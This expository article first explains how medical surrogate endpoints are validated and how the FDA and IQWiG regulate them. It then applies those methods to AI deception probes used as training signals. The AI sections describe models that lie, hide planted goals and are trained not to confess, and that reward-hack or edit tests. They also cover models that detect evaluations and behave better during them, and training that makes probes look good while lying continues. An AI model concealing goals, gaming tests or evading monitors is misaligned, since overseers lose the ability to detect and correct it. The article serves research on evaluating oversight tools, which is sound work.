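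The conditions also guarantee Prentice's definition only when the marker has two values. Buyse and Molenberghs constructed a counterexample with three values. Suppose 20% of patients with a low marker recover, 50% with a medium one and 80% with a high one, whichever treatment they take. The placebo group has 50 patients with a low marker, 300 with a medium one and 150 with a high one. The drug group has 150, 100 and 250. The drug has changed the marker, and recovery depends only on the marker, but 280 patients recover in each group.

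In practice, researchers can confirm that a treatment affects the outcome only by running a trial long enough to measure that outcome, and by then the treatment no longer needs a surrogate. The result would be useful only for other treatments, which Prentice's definition does not cover.

### The proportion of the effect explained

In 1992 Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin replaced the yes-or-no test with an estimate of how much of the treatment's effect passes through the marker:

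PE = (β − β_S) / β

where β is the treatment's effect on the outcome and β_S is the effect that remains after adjusting for the marker. If nothing remains, PE is 1. They wanted the lower end of the confidence interval to exceed some high value, such as 0.5 or 0.75.

In the eye trial, β was 0.66 and β_S was 0.36 (both log odds ratios), so PE was 0.45, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.30 to 4.35. Buyse and Molenberghs calculate that with ten times as many patients and the same results, the interval would have run from 0.22 to 0.75.

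An interval that includes −30% and 435% suggests that PE is not a proportion. For example, if T = 0.5S − 1.0Z, the treatment's effect adjusted for S is always −1.0. If the treatment raises S by 1.9, its total effect on T, β, is −0.05, and PE is −19, or −1,900%. If it raises S by 2.1, β is +0.05, and PE is 21, or 2,100%. This small difference changes PE so much because β is in the denominator and close to zero. PE is stable only when the treatment's effect on the outcome is large and precisely measured, in which case a surrogate is unnecessary.

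Buyse and Molenberghs suggested reporting two quantities instead. One is the association between marker and outcome after adjusting for treatment, which was strong in the eye trial. The other is the relative effect, which is the treatment's effect on the outcome (β) divided by its effect on the marker (α). It was 0.94, so interferon had almost the same effect on both measures, although the confidence interval was again very wide (0.20 to 3.15). Someone could multiply a new drug's effect on the marker by 0.94 to predict its effect on sight, but this assumes that the ratio is the same for the new drug, which can't be checked with a single trial.

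### Regression across trials

The obvious remedy is to use many trials. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, developed the approach that cancer researchers now use most. Each trial i gives an estimate αᵢ of the treatment's effect on the marker and an estimate βᵢ of its effect on the outcome. A second step fits a line through these pairs:

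βᵢ = λ₀ + λ₁αᵢ + error

The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in βᵢ that the line accounts for. A value of 1 means the effect on the marker predicts the effect on the outcome exactly, and 0 means it is no help. Each trial contributes a randomised comparison, so confounding matters much less than it does in correlations between patients. The marker doesn't have to be on the causal path either, because the method tests only whether the prediction works.

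*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* shows how much R² can vary. Disease-free survival is the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies, and progression-free survival is the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies.

| Marker and outcome | Trials and patients | Trial-level R² (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete response for relapse or death, breast cancer treated before surgery | 12 trials, 11,955 patients | 0.03 (0 to 0.25) |
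| Disease-free for overall survival, early HER2-positive breast cancer | 8 trials, 21,480 patients | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.00) |
| Progression-free for overall survival, advanced colorectal cancer, older trials | 10 trials, 1,744 patients | 0.98 (0.88 to 1.00) |
| The same, later analysis | 22 trials, 16,762 patients | 0.46 (0.24 to 0.68) |

Disease-free survival is the successful surrogate here, though the figure of 0.85 excludes one outlying trial. It would also save a lot of time, since in these trials it took about six years for 20% of patients to relapse or die, and about 13 years for 20% to die.

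The colorectal figures are more worrying, because progression-free survival looked like an almost perfect surrogate and then became a weaker one. In the older trials, patients had few options left once their cancer progressed. Later patients could take other effective drugs, so the timing of progression had less influence on when they died. A surrogate can therefore lose its validity even if the disease, the marker and the way of measuring it stay the same.

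A developer also needs to know how large an effect on the marker is large enough, which can't be learned from a high R² alone. Statisticians use the surrogate threshold effect for this, the smallest effect on the marker that predicts a benefit with confidence. Suppose each point of improvement in a marker has been associated with 0.5 points of improvement in the outcome, and 95% of trials fall within 0.6 points of that prediction. A drug that improves the marker by 1 point has a predicted benefit of 0.5, with a plausible range from −0.1 to 1.1. The whole range is above zero only if the drug improves the marker by more than 1.2 points, so the threshold is 1.2.

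Applying such a line to a new drug still takes judgement, because the drug may have side effects that the earlier ones lacked, as torcetrapib did. If those effects appear only after the trial has measured the marker and ended, nobody will see them. The intercept λ₀ also matters, because a line that doesn't pass through the origin predicts a benefit or harm from a drug that leaves the marker unchanged. The method also needs a set of finished trials that measured both the marker and the outcome, which new fields don't have.

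### Principal stratification

A different approach treats each patient as having two possible marker readings, S(0) without the treatment and S(1) with it, and two possible outcomes. Principal stratification, which Frangakis and Rubin introduced in 2002, sorts patients by the pair S(0), S(1). The pair includes both possible readings, so it doesn't depend on whether the patient is treated. Treated and untreated patients with the same pair can therefore be compared fairly, unlike those who only share the same observed reading.

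Frangakis and Rubin then required a property they called causal necessity. If the treatment would not change a patient's marker, so that S(0) = S(1), it should not change the patient's outcome either. The marker used for gamma-interferon almost certainly fails this test, since the drug prevented infections without detectably changing it. They also required the marker to predict the outcome well in future studies that measure only the marker.

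The drawback is that nobody observes both readings in the same patient. Someone on the drug has a measured S(1), but their S(0) has to be estimated. *Informed decision‐making* (Weir and Taylor, 2022) describes Bayesian methods that fill in the missing values, but the answer depends partly on assumptions the data can't test. Causal necessity also doesn't protect against a drug like torcetrapib, which changed the marker but did harm by another route.

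### Germany's thresholds

None of these methods ends in a yes or a no, and an agency has to give one. The clearest rule comes from IQWiG, the German institute that assesses whether drugs benefit patients and advises the committee responsible for coverage. IQWiG's *Validity of surrogate endpoints in oncology* (2011) sorts markers by R, the correlation across trials between effects on the marker and effects on the outcome:

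| Correlation of effects | Verdict on the marker | What an effect on the marker can establish |
|---|---|---|
| R of at least 0.85 (R² of about 0.72) | Valid | A benefit to patients |
| R between 0.7 and 0.85 | Unclear | A benefit only if the effect exceeds the surrogate threshold effect |
| R of 0.7 or less (R² of 0.49) | Not valid | Nothing |

IQWiG counts the correlation as high if the lower end of its confidence interval is at least 0.85. If the correlation is in the unclear range, IQWiG accepts a result as proof only when the entire 95% confidence interval for the new drug's effect on the marker exceeds the threshold effect. If only the 80% interval does, IQWiG calls the result an indication, a weaker finding. These conclusions assume that the validation studies are highly reliable. If they aren't, IQWiG downgrades the conclusion or draws none.

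These rules are demanding. Disease-free survival in HER2-positive breast cancer has an R² of 0.85, but the lower end of its interval is 0.67, or an R of 0.82, so one of the best surrogates in cancer research would fall in the unclear row. Progression-free survival in colorectal cancer would have counted as valid based on the older trials, but as not valid based on the later estimate, an R of about 0.68. When IQWiG reviewed 21 publications on colon and breast cancer in 2011, it rated their overall reliability as low. It did not consider even disease-free survival in colon cancer proven, although both studies that examined it found a high correlation.

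Buch and Schönstein (2025), in *Evaluation of surrogate validation approaches accepted in German health technology assessment*, simulated how often a good surrogate would pass. With five trials of 1,000 patients each, and a treatment that cut the rates of progression and death by 30%, the threshold method yielded proof only about 40% of the time, and the stricter correlation method did so less often. Both researchers work for the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim, which would gain from easier rules, but the result is plausible because five trials give very few points for fitting a line. They suggest dropping the requirement that the whole prediction interval lie above zero, which would let through more surrogates, both good and bad.

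IQWiG's *General Methods* (2025), the current edition, still describes most surrogates as unreliable and normally accepts one only after validation in similar patients and for drugs with a comparable mode of action. It also says that there is no generally accepted criterion of validity, so the 0.85 threshold is a convention. IQWiG can be strict because it does not license drugs. A company whose surrogate fails the test can still sell the drug in Germany, but will find it harder to claim an added benefit over existing treatment.

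### The FDA's three categories

When it reviews drugs, the FDA judges surrogates case by case. It calls a marker a candidate surrogate while researchers are still evaluating whether it predicts a benefit. A reasonably likely surrogate has a strong biological or clinical rationale but too little trial data to validate it. A validated surrogate has evidence that effects on it reliably predict effects on a clinical outcome. Lower LDL cholesterol, for example, is a validated surrogate for a reduced risk of cardiovascular events.

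A marker's category is specific to a context of use, meaning what the marker is for and under what conditions. The FDA publishes a table of surrogates that companies have used or could use. Each entry specifies the disease, the patients, the drug's mechanism and the type of approval. In *Establishing a Public Resource for Acceptable Surrogate Endpoints* (2022), Agyeman, Siegel and Leptak, who work at the FDA, count more than 100 combinations of disease and patient group. The same blood test can be validated in one row, reasonably likely in a second and absent for another disease.

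A marker in the table has not necessarily passed any of the statistical tests above. Weir and Taylor point out that the FDA lists markers because it accepted them before or might accept them in future, and that the listed markers may have no formal validation.

The two standards can be far apart. Pathological complete response has a trial-level R² of 0.03, but the FDA classes it as reasonably likely to predict long-term benefit. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* finds this ambiguous from a statistician's point of view but tenable from a doctor's, because the response helps decide what treatment a woman needs next.

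Other reviews suggest that breast cancer is no exception. *FDA Acceptance of Surrogate End Points for Cancer Drug Approval* examined about 194 approvals of cancer drugs on surrogates between 1992 and 2019. In about one in three, the FDA was using that surrogate for the first time in that type of cancer. Weir and Taylor give the breakdown of how well the surrogates correlated with survival:

| Published correlation with survival | Share of approvals |
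|---|---|
| None documented | 61% |
| Low (0.7 or less) | 16% |
| Medium | 2% |
| High (0.85 or more) | 5% |
| Varied between studies | 17% |

"None documented" means nobody had published a correlation, so some of these markers may be good surrogates. But only 89 of the 194 approvals used the accelerated route, which exists for uncertain surrogates. The rest were regular approvals, for which a surrogate is supposed to be validated already.

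Agencies that decide which treatments to pay for often have little more evidence to work with. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* reviewed 18 cancer appraisals by NICE, which advises the health service in England. The appraisals relied on 37 surrogates, and cited evidence from randomised trials for 11, observational evidence for 7, clinical opinion for 12 and nothing for the other 7.

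A surrogate may also exaggerate a real benefit. Weir and Taylor cite a comparison of 185 trials in leading medical journals. Of the trials that measured a surrogate, 62% found a positive effect, compared with 37% of those that measured an outcome patients care about. Effects were also 28–48% larger on average in the surrogate trials. The two sets of trials tested different treatments, so the comparison doesn't directly measure exaggeration, but it does mean an agency shouldn't assume that a 30% improvement in a marker will become a 30% improvement in health.

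### Approval first, proof later

The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992, in response to the AIDS epidemic. A company can sell a drug for a serious condition after showing an effect on a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit, but it must then run a confirmatory trial to verify that benefit. The drug gets full approval if the trial succeeds, and the FDA can withdraw it if the trial fails. The most recent thorough review, *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026), was written for an American institute that assesses whether drugs are worth their prices. It reports 278 accelerated approvals between 1992 and 2021, half of which converted to full approval, after a median of 3.2 years.

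The best-known failure of the system is aducanumab, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug. It clears plaques of a protein called beta-amyloid from the brain, but whether this helps patients was in dispute. Biogen had already run trials that measured patients' mental decline, and the FDA's outside advisers voted that the results did not justify approval. In June 2021 the FDA granted accelerated approval anyway, based on the plaque clearance. Three advisers resigned, and Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, agreed to pay for the drug only under certain conditions. Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024.

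A surrogate is meant to stand in for outcome data that don't exist yet. Aducanumab's outcome data already existed, and were disappointing, when the FDA turned to the surrogate. A congressional investigation raised the possibility that accelerated approval had been used to get around those data. Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed people from drug companies, insurers, patient groups and elsewhere, who said the signs that a drug will later fail included this "salvage" use of a surrogate and a small effect on the surrogate.

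In 2016, the FDA approved eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, over strong internal objections. Boys with the disease make almost none of the muscle protein dystrophin. People with a milder disease, Becker muscular dystrophy, typically make 10–50% of the normal amount in a shortened form, so raising dystrophin was a sensible goal. Key FDA staff thought a level of at least 10% would be reasonably likely to help, but eteplirsen produced less than 1% in the trials, and patients did not do better on a walking test. Even people who accept dystrophin as a surrogate can object to the approval, because the effect was far below any threshold the evidence supported.

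The company, Sarepta, then missed its deadline for confirmatory data and kept selling the drug. In November 2025 it published confirmatory results for two similar drugs, which made no significant difference to patients' ability to climb stairs after 96 weeks. Sarepta still plans to seek full approval for both.

In 2022, a federal inspector found that 104 drugs had unfinished confirmatory trials and that 35 of them were behind schedule. Companies have little reason to hurry a trial that could force them to stop selling a drug. Patients also have little reason to join, since they might get a placebo when their doctor can already prescribe the drug.

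The Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act, which Congress passed in late 2022, lets the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval, gives it a faster procedure for withdrawing approval, and obliges companies to report progress every 180 days instead of once a year. The FDA's draft guidance *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025) covers how the agency plans to interpret "under way". According to a summary by Kaltenboeck and colleagues, the trial would need a realistic completion date, evidence of progress towards it, and a first patient enrolled. Labels must also state that the benefit is uncertain. According to RAPS's *Accelerated approval*, a trade news report, the FDA will not consider the accelerated route if an adequate confirmatory trial isn't feasible.

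The FDA's lack of legal authority was only part of the problem before 2022. FDA Law Blog's *When is a confirmatory trial underway or conducted with due diligence* (2025) notes that the agency could already withdraw a drug if the company did not pursue its trial diligently. Practice had also begun to change before the new law. The FDA withdrew 6 accelerated approvals for cancer between 1999 and 2021, and has withdrawn 25 since. Most companies agree to a withdrawal when the FDA asks. Only three have contested one. Two of those cases took 11 and 30 months under the old procedure, and the third took 7 months under the new one.

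For cancer drugs, the average time to full approval fell from 4.3 years for 1992–2013 to 2.3 years for 2014–2024, and the average time to withdrawal fell from 9.5 years to 3.2. The later averages are too low because they leave out the slowest cases, which were still undecided when researchers calculated them. But a trend towards faster decisions is believable, given the number of recent withdrawals.

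Regulators find it harder to act quickly when the evidence conflicts. In 2016 the FDA gave accelerated approval to obeticholic acid for a chronic liver disease. By 2024 a randomised trial had not shown that the drug reduced deaths or liver transplants, although a comparison with untreated patients outside the trial had shown an improvement. Some patients had suffered serious liver injuries. The FDA refused full approval but left the drug on sale while it considered more data, and the company withdrew it in 2025 at the FDA's request.

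### Cancer drugs after approval

A drug can receive full approval without anyone having shown that it benefits patients. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite a study of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017 based on progression-free survival and were later converted to full approval. A third of them had not been shown to lengthen life or improve its quality. That figure excludes drugs that were not converted, so the share of all such accelerated approvals with a demonstrated benefit must be below two thirds.

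Some of the drugs without a demonstrated benefit probably do help. Many trials let patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug once their cancer progresses, which shrinks any difference in survival. Other trials were too small to detect a difference. In a few cases, a drug delayed progression but patients died sooner. This happened mostly when the delay was small or the drug was very toxic, and companies have traditionally tested cancer drugs at the highest dose patients can tolerate.

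The FDA approved bevacizumab for metastatic breast cancer in 2008 because it delayed progression. Confirmatory trials found no gain in survival, partly because the treatment itself caused deaths, and the FDA withdrew that approval in 2011. A surrogate such as progression-free survival is meant to predict a treatment's benefit, so regulators need another way to learn about its harms. A safety board watches for harm during a trial, but no such board monitors patients who take the drug on prescription.

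### When waiting costs lives

The argument for accepting uncertain surrogates is that patients also die while regulators wait for certainty. Accelerated approval brought early HIV drugs to people who would have died before a long trial ended, and imatinib to people with chronic myeloid leukaemia. Merck says it made the cancer drug pembrolizumab available about three years sooner. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite a study estimating that early access to cancer drugs had added 263,000 years of life across 911,000 patients by 2022. That averages about three and a half months per patient, though some gained much more and others gained nothing.

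A rough calculation shows when approving a drug on a surrogate is a good bet. Suppose a disease with no treatment kills 10,000 people a year, and a new drug improves a surrogate for it. If the surrogate is right, the drug will prevent 2,000 deaths a year, and if it is wrong, the drug will cause 500. A confirmatory trial takes three years. Over that time, approving the drug now prevents 6,000 deaths in the good case and causes 1,500 in the bad one. Early approval therefore saves lives on average if the surrogate has more than a 20% chance of being right, a threshold that a surrogate IQWiG would reject could easily meet.

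The answer changes if patients already have a treatment that prevents 1,500 deaths a year and would give it up for the new drug. The net gain in the good case falls to 500 lives a year and the loss in the bad case rises to 2,000, so the surrogate now needs an 80% chance of being right. This is why the accelerated route is limited to serious conditions with few good alternatives. Regulators have not always limited expedited programmes as a whole to such cases. Weir and Taylor report that 73% of drugs newly licensed in the United States in 2018 went through an expedited programme, and that many were for conditions such as gout and high blood pressure.

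The bet also depends on how quickly somebody discovers that it has gone wrong. If a useless drug for the untreatable disease stays on sale for ten years instead of three, 5,000 people die in the bad case instead of 1,500, and the break-even chance rises from 20% to about 45%. A firm deadline for the confirmatory trial therefore lets a regulator justify accepting weaker surrogates.

This bargain is harder to keep when a disease is very rare. Fewer than 150 people in the United States have Barth syndrome, an inherited disease that weakens the heart and muscles. The drug for it, elamipretide, failed in the randomised part of its trial, and the FDA at first refused to review the application. After rejecting a second application, the agency suggested the strength of a thigh muscle as a surrogate and granted accelerated approval on that basis in September 2025. The small company that developed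 the drug had planned to pay for a confirmatory trial by selling a voucher for faster FDA review, which it would receive on approval, so it could not easily have started the trial before approval. The FDA let it begin enrolling patients in early 2026.

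## Testing an interpretability signal as a surrogate

AI developers have no established standard for deciding when a deception probe can stand in for a measurement of deception. Medicine's criteria for surrogates could supply one, but applying them to training runs is still only a proposal. The closest published attempt concerns ordinary software. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026), of Spotify, asks when a company can release a change to a product built on a language model because it did well in an automated test, without first trying it on real users. The paper treats each product change the way medical statisticians treat a trial.

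### The training run as the unit of evidence

The same step works for a probe. The table gives the counterparts.

| In medicine | In training a model |
|---|---|
| A patient | One answer from one model |
| A randomised trial | Two training runs, one with the change under study and one without it |
| The marker | The probe's average score |
| The clinical outcome | How often the model lies, measured without the probe |
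| Correlation among patients | The probe's accuracy on one model's answers |
| Trial-level R² | How well changes in the score predict changes in lying, across pairs of runs |
| A class of drugs | A kind of training change, such as new data or a penalty on the score |

An AUROC of 0.95 computed from 10,000 answers by one model corresponds to a correlation among patients. More answers would make it more precise but would not make it evidence about training. Schultzberg proves that the two kinds of evidence can disagree completely. Prentice's conditions can hold exactly within every trial while the treatment's effect on the marker does not predict whether the outcome will improve. They can also fail within every trial even though the treatment's effects on the marker and the outcome are always equal. Medical researchers who want to use AI predictions as surrogate outcomes face the same problem.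 *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (2026) warns that a good surrogate needs different properties from a model that predicts well.

Suppose a company tests five changes to its training data. For each change, it trains one model with the change and one without, then compares their average probe scores, out of 100, and how often they lie. In a second case, runs 4 and 5 leave the data unchanged and instead add the probe's score to the loss. The table shows invented results for both cases, in percentage points.

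| Run | Fall in probe score | Fall in lying if all five runs change the data | Fall in lying if runs 4 and 5 penalise the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 20 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 30 | 13 | 13 |
| 4 | 40 | 19 | 2 |
| 5 | 50 | 24 | −3 (lying rises) |

When all five runs change the data, R² is about 0.997, and each one-point drop in the score is associated with a half-point drop in lying. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation has a lower bound of about 0.97, so the probe would pass even IQWiG's 0.85 test. The surrogate threshold effect is about 7 points, so if a sixth change to the data lowered the score by more than that, the company could be fairly confident that lying had fallen too.

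Adding the two penalised runs lowers R² to about 0.29 and makes the slope negative. A line fitted to the first three runs would have predicted that lying would fall by 18 and 22 points in the other two. The confidence interval for the correlation is now about −0.96 to 0.66, so five runs are too few to establish that the true slope is negative, but they do show that the earlier relationship did not carry over. Better data lowered the score by making the model lie less, whereas a penalty can lower the score without making the model lie less. Validating a signal for changes in training data therefore does not validate it as a training penalty, for much the same reason that evidence from statins could not validate LDL cholesterol as a surrogate for torcetrapib.

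The company could drop the two awkward runs and report 0.997. That would be legitimate only if it had declared penalties a separate class before seeing the results, and if it never used the figure to defend a penalty. Pooling classes can also make a useless signal look good. Schultzberg constructs two classes of change with an R² of zero in each and 0.81 when combined, which can happen if one class has larger average effects on both measures. A rule fitted to the pooled data and meant to keep harmful releases to 5% let through 10.6% in the weaker class.

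Even "penalties on a probe's score" may be too broad a class. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes models trained with the gradient through a probe as the only alignment signal, plus a KL penalty. The researchers kept the probe frozen in one version and updated it after every change to the model in the other. They measured harmfulness separately, by grading the models' answers to 100 harmful requests. With the frozen probe, the models' activations soon crossed its dividing line, but the models kept giving harmful answers. Training against the updated probe substantially reduced harmfulness, with little loss of general ability.

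The improved models rarely refused. Asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, taking "bomb" to mean delicious. That answer is harmless, but it might not satisfy a developer who wanted the model to recognise dangerous requests. The researchers also trained a model to be more honest and chose its best checkpoint using the same benchmark that measured honesty, which could have inflated that result. Still, the contrast between frozen and updated probes is the one the five-run example suggests looking for, and it comes from real training runs.

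Noise in the measurements can hide a good surrogate. In Schultzberg's model,

observed R² ≈ κ_S · κ_T · true R²

where κ_S and κ_T are the shares of the variation in each effect that are real rather than sampling error. If κ_S is 0.8 and κ_T is 0.5, a true R² of 0.6 will look like 0.24. In the five-run example, suppose the models without the changes lie in 40% of their answers and the company tests every model on only 200 questions. Sampling error in the lying rates alone would then bring the R² of 0.997 down to about 0.75. Schultzberg's remedy is to estimate the sampling error and subtract it from the observed variances, which works tolerably with a few hundred past changes. A company with five pairs of training runs would do better to ask more questions.

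Schultzberg also tested the whole procedure on real data from 183 headline changes on the website Upworthy. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was how many people clicked. The corrected R² was 0.023. To be approved without a live trial, a headline would have had to improve its rating by 134 points on a 100-point scale, so none qualified. Clarity is an unlikely predictor of clicks, and a better-chosen rating might have done better. But the procedure was right to approve nothing when the rating was precise but measured the wrong thing.

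### Measuring lies without the probe

All of this requires a measure of lying that doesn't use the probe. The simplest is a test with known answers. In Liars' Bench, a data set of model replies, a reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise gets right, which excludes honest mistakes. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses these labels to fit probes, then scores them on kinds of lie absent from the fitting data. In one, a user states a harmful purpose and the model denies knowing the answer to their question. In another, the model claims the opposite of its established description of itself.

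Testing probes on several kinds of lie matters because they can learn the wrong thing from their training examples. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier linear probes and finds that they differ mainly in their training data, with some datasets separating lying from irrelevant cues better than others. Measuring the target on several kinds of lie is also useful, because a penalised model might give up only the kind that the test covers.

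Labels of this sort can be unreliable. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently call strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to create a false belief in order to achieve something. In a scenario from the honesty benchmark MASK, the model is a secret agent guarding documents under the White House, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its ramrod posture and assured him that everything was secure. MASK would mark this as dishonest, but Gemini may have been writing fiction. When asked who would be likely to write prompts like these, Gemini often named AI safety researchers.

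A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. A model that says it is Qwen after such a prompt is arguably not lying.

Training can make a surrogate test misleading by changing the ambiguous cases. If a penalty made a model less willing to play characters, its score on MASK would improve even though it was no more honest with real users. The grader can introduce a similar error. Suppose a model lies in 40% of its answers both before and after training, but the lies become subtler, and the share that a grading model catches drops from 90% to 70%. Measured lying then falls from 36% to 28% of answers. Asking more questions would only make the company more confident in an improvement that never happened. People would have to check samples of answers from before and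 after training to find out that the grader had become less sensitive.

Smith and colleagues see more promise in agents, because an agent's actions can contradict its words. The coding model is a fairly favourable case because the log shows whether it edited the tests and the report shows what it told the user. Whether the model misled the user deliberately remains uncertain.

### Models with a planted goal

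Researchers can also build a model with a known fault and see whether anyone finds it. In the best-known case, a 2025 study, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model the hidden objective of getting high scores from the reward models used in training. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams that did not know the objective identified it in an auditing game, using sparse autoencoders among other techniques.

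To study more than one planted goal, researchers from Anthropic and its fellowship programme built *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a set of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. They planted each behaviour by training some models on conversations that showed it and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to admit to the behaviour, again in two ways.

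An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model, then made ten guesses about what was hidden. It had 16 attempts per model with each set of tools.

| Tools given to the investigator | Behaviour identified |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus a second model that writes varied openings for the target to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

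Tools that read or alter the model's internals raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for models trained with documents and given the weaker of the two kinds of training against confession. They made hardly any difference for models trained with conversations. Part of the problem was that the investigator sometimes had the right evidence but failed to draw the conclusion.

Training the models not to confess is a small demonstration of obfuscation. If a developer had used a model's answer to the question "do you have a hidden goal?" as the signal, that signal would have improved greatly, yet every model still showed its planted behaviour more than the original Llama did. Sheshadri and colleagues arranged this on purpose by mixing examples of the behaviour into the training, so the result doesn't show how often it would happen by accident. It does provide a set of models for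 which we know the correct verdict on the signal.

A company could test a training method on such models by planting the behaviours, training each model with and without the probe's score as a penalty, and counting how often the behaviour still appears in situations designed to bring it out. Fourteen behaviours would give 14 pairs of runs, almost three times as many as in the five-run example.

The weak point of testing with planted faults is that they may not resemble natural ones. Szablewski and colleagues used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks, including a fondness for Italian food, in small models. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but how easily interpretability tools found the quirk still depended heavily on the training method. A quirk usually became much harder to find when the team passed it on by training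 a fresh model on the first model's conversations.

Planting a behaviour can also damage the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 published models with a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The models' reasoning was easy to distinguish from the original model's, and they had become worse at conversation. Retraining them by direct preference optimisation repaired much of this. The logit lens, which translates activations into words the model might say next, tended to work better on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. So unrealistic training can make a hidden behaviour either too hard to find or, as Szablewski and colleagues suspect, too easy. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether success on planted behaviours transfers to natural ones.

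Failure in a test on planted models is therefore stronger evidence than success. If the score improves but the planted behaviour stays, the training method has clearly failed, because the behaviour is known to be there. If the behaviour improves too, the method has worked on faults installed in a few hours of extra training, and it may not work on faults that arise in other ways.

### Checks after training

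A company can run three checks on a finished model, whether it trained the model on an interpretability signal or only uses the signal to monitor it.

Probes often go stale after ordinary model updates, which is a reason to refit them. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, froze probes for four properties and tested them after 12 kinds of update to two models. Compressing the models hardly affected the probes, but after light fine-tuning, 43% to 54% of them lost at least 0.05 AUROC. Probes for private information degraded most, and probes for whether a model would refuse degraded least. New probes recovered most of the loss, so the information had usually moved rather than disappeared. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), training on a coding reward lowered a frozen probe's score from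 0.864 to 0.714, while probes refitted during training fell only to 0.792.

If the refitted probe is accurate and detects as much deception as before training, the lower score on the old probe did not mean that the model had become less deceptive. It is a worse sign if no refitted probe works. Nanda feared this outcome for probes updated during training, but the experiment from Zurich and Tübingen gives some evidence against it. A probe trained from scratch on the finished models separated the classes about as well as one trained on the original model.

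What this check can show depends on the text used. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) reports that probes used as a training reward still flagged nearly all of a fixed set of hacking responses afterwards, with few false alarms. This shows that the trained model still represents hacking recognisably when it processes those responses. Testing whether the probes would also catch hacks the model devises itself requires labelled hacks from the trained model.

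The second check uses held-out signals of a different kind from the one used in training. A monitor that reads the model's actions is a better choice than a second linear probe, which may fail in the same cases as the first. If two signals each miss 20% of deceptive models and their misses are unrelated, only 4% escape both, but if both signals miss the same models, the figure stays at 20%. A held-out signal also becomes less reliable if a team keeps retraining the model until that signal looks good.

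The third check is whether a probe's accuracy depends at all on what the model learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. They had not corrected for testing thousands of regions at once. Interpretability tools can produce similar results from neural networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

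The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on many randomised copies of the network and compare. With B copies,

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the real model) / (B + 1)

Twenty randomised copies are enough for a p-value just under 0.05, and they don't need to be trained. Probes on every layer of BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones far better than chance, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from 100 randomised copies. The words of a review already reveal its tone, and much of that information remains after passing through random weights. For grammatical categories, the trained model beat the random copies only in its middle layers.

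Lies may also differ from true statements in their wording. Suppose a refitted deception probe reaches an AUROC of 0.85 on the finished model, but the same procedure reaches 0.84 on random networks. The probe is then mostly detecting differences in the text, and its score is little evidence about the model. Even a probe that scores much higher on the finished model than on random networks may be tracking something else the model has learned, such as topic.

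### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

AI developers can run some experiments that drug companies can't. A developer can observe both of the readings that principal stratification needs by training one copy of a checkpoint with the signal and another without it, then asking both the same question. A developer can also repeat a run with a different random seed, whereas a drug company can't give the same patients a drug for the first time more than once. Repeating runs matters because Zhou and Tao's runs ended anywhere from 9% to 94% hacking. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* repeats its probe-reward runs over three seeds, and hacking stayed low in all of them.

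Runs that differ only in their seed show how much the results depend on chance. But they share a starting model, a probe and a data set, so 20 of them are closer to one thorough trial than to 20 separate trials.

Other differences make the developer's task harder than the medical researcher's. A model that recognises a test might behave better during it, whereas a patient can't choose to survive because she knows she is in a trial. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) note in *EvalDetectBench* that frontier models can often tell when they are being evaluated, which undermines the results if they behave differently in real use. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to have recognised the evaluation. It also cites a finding that when reasoning models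 say they are being tested, this has little effect on what they do. Recognition is therefore a reason to doubt a good result, but it doesn't prove the result false. It still matters because it affects the outcome measure, T, and the whole method assumes that at least T is reliable.

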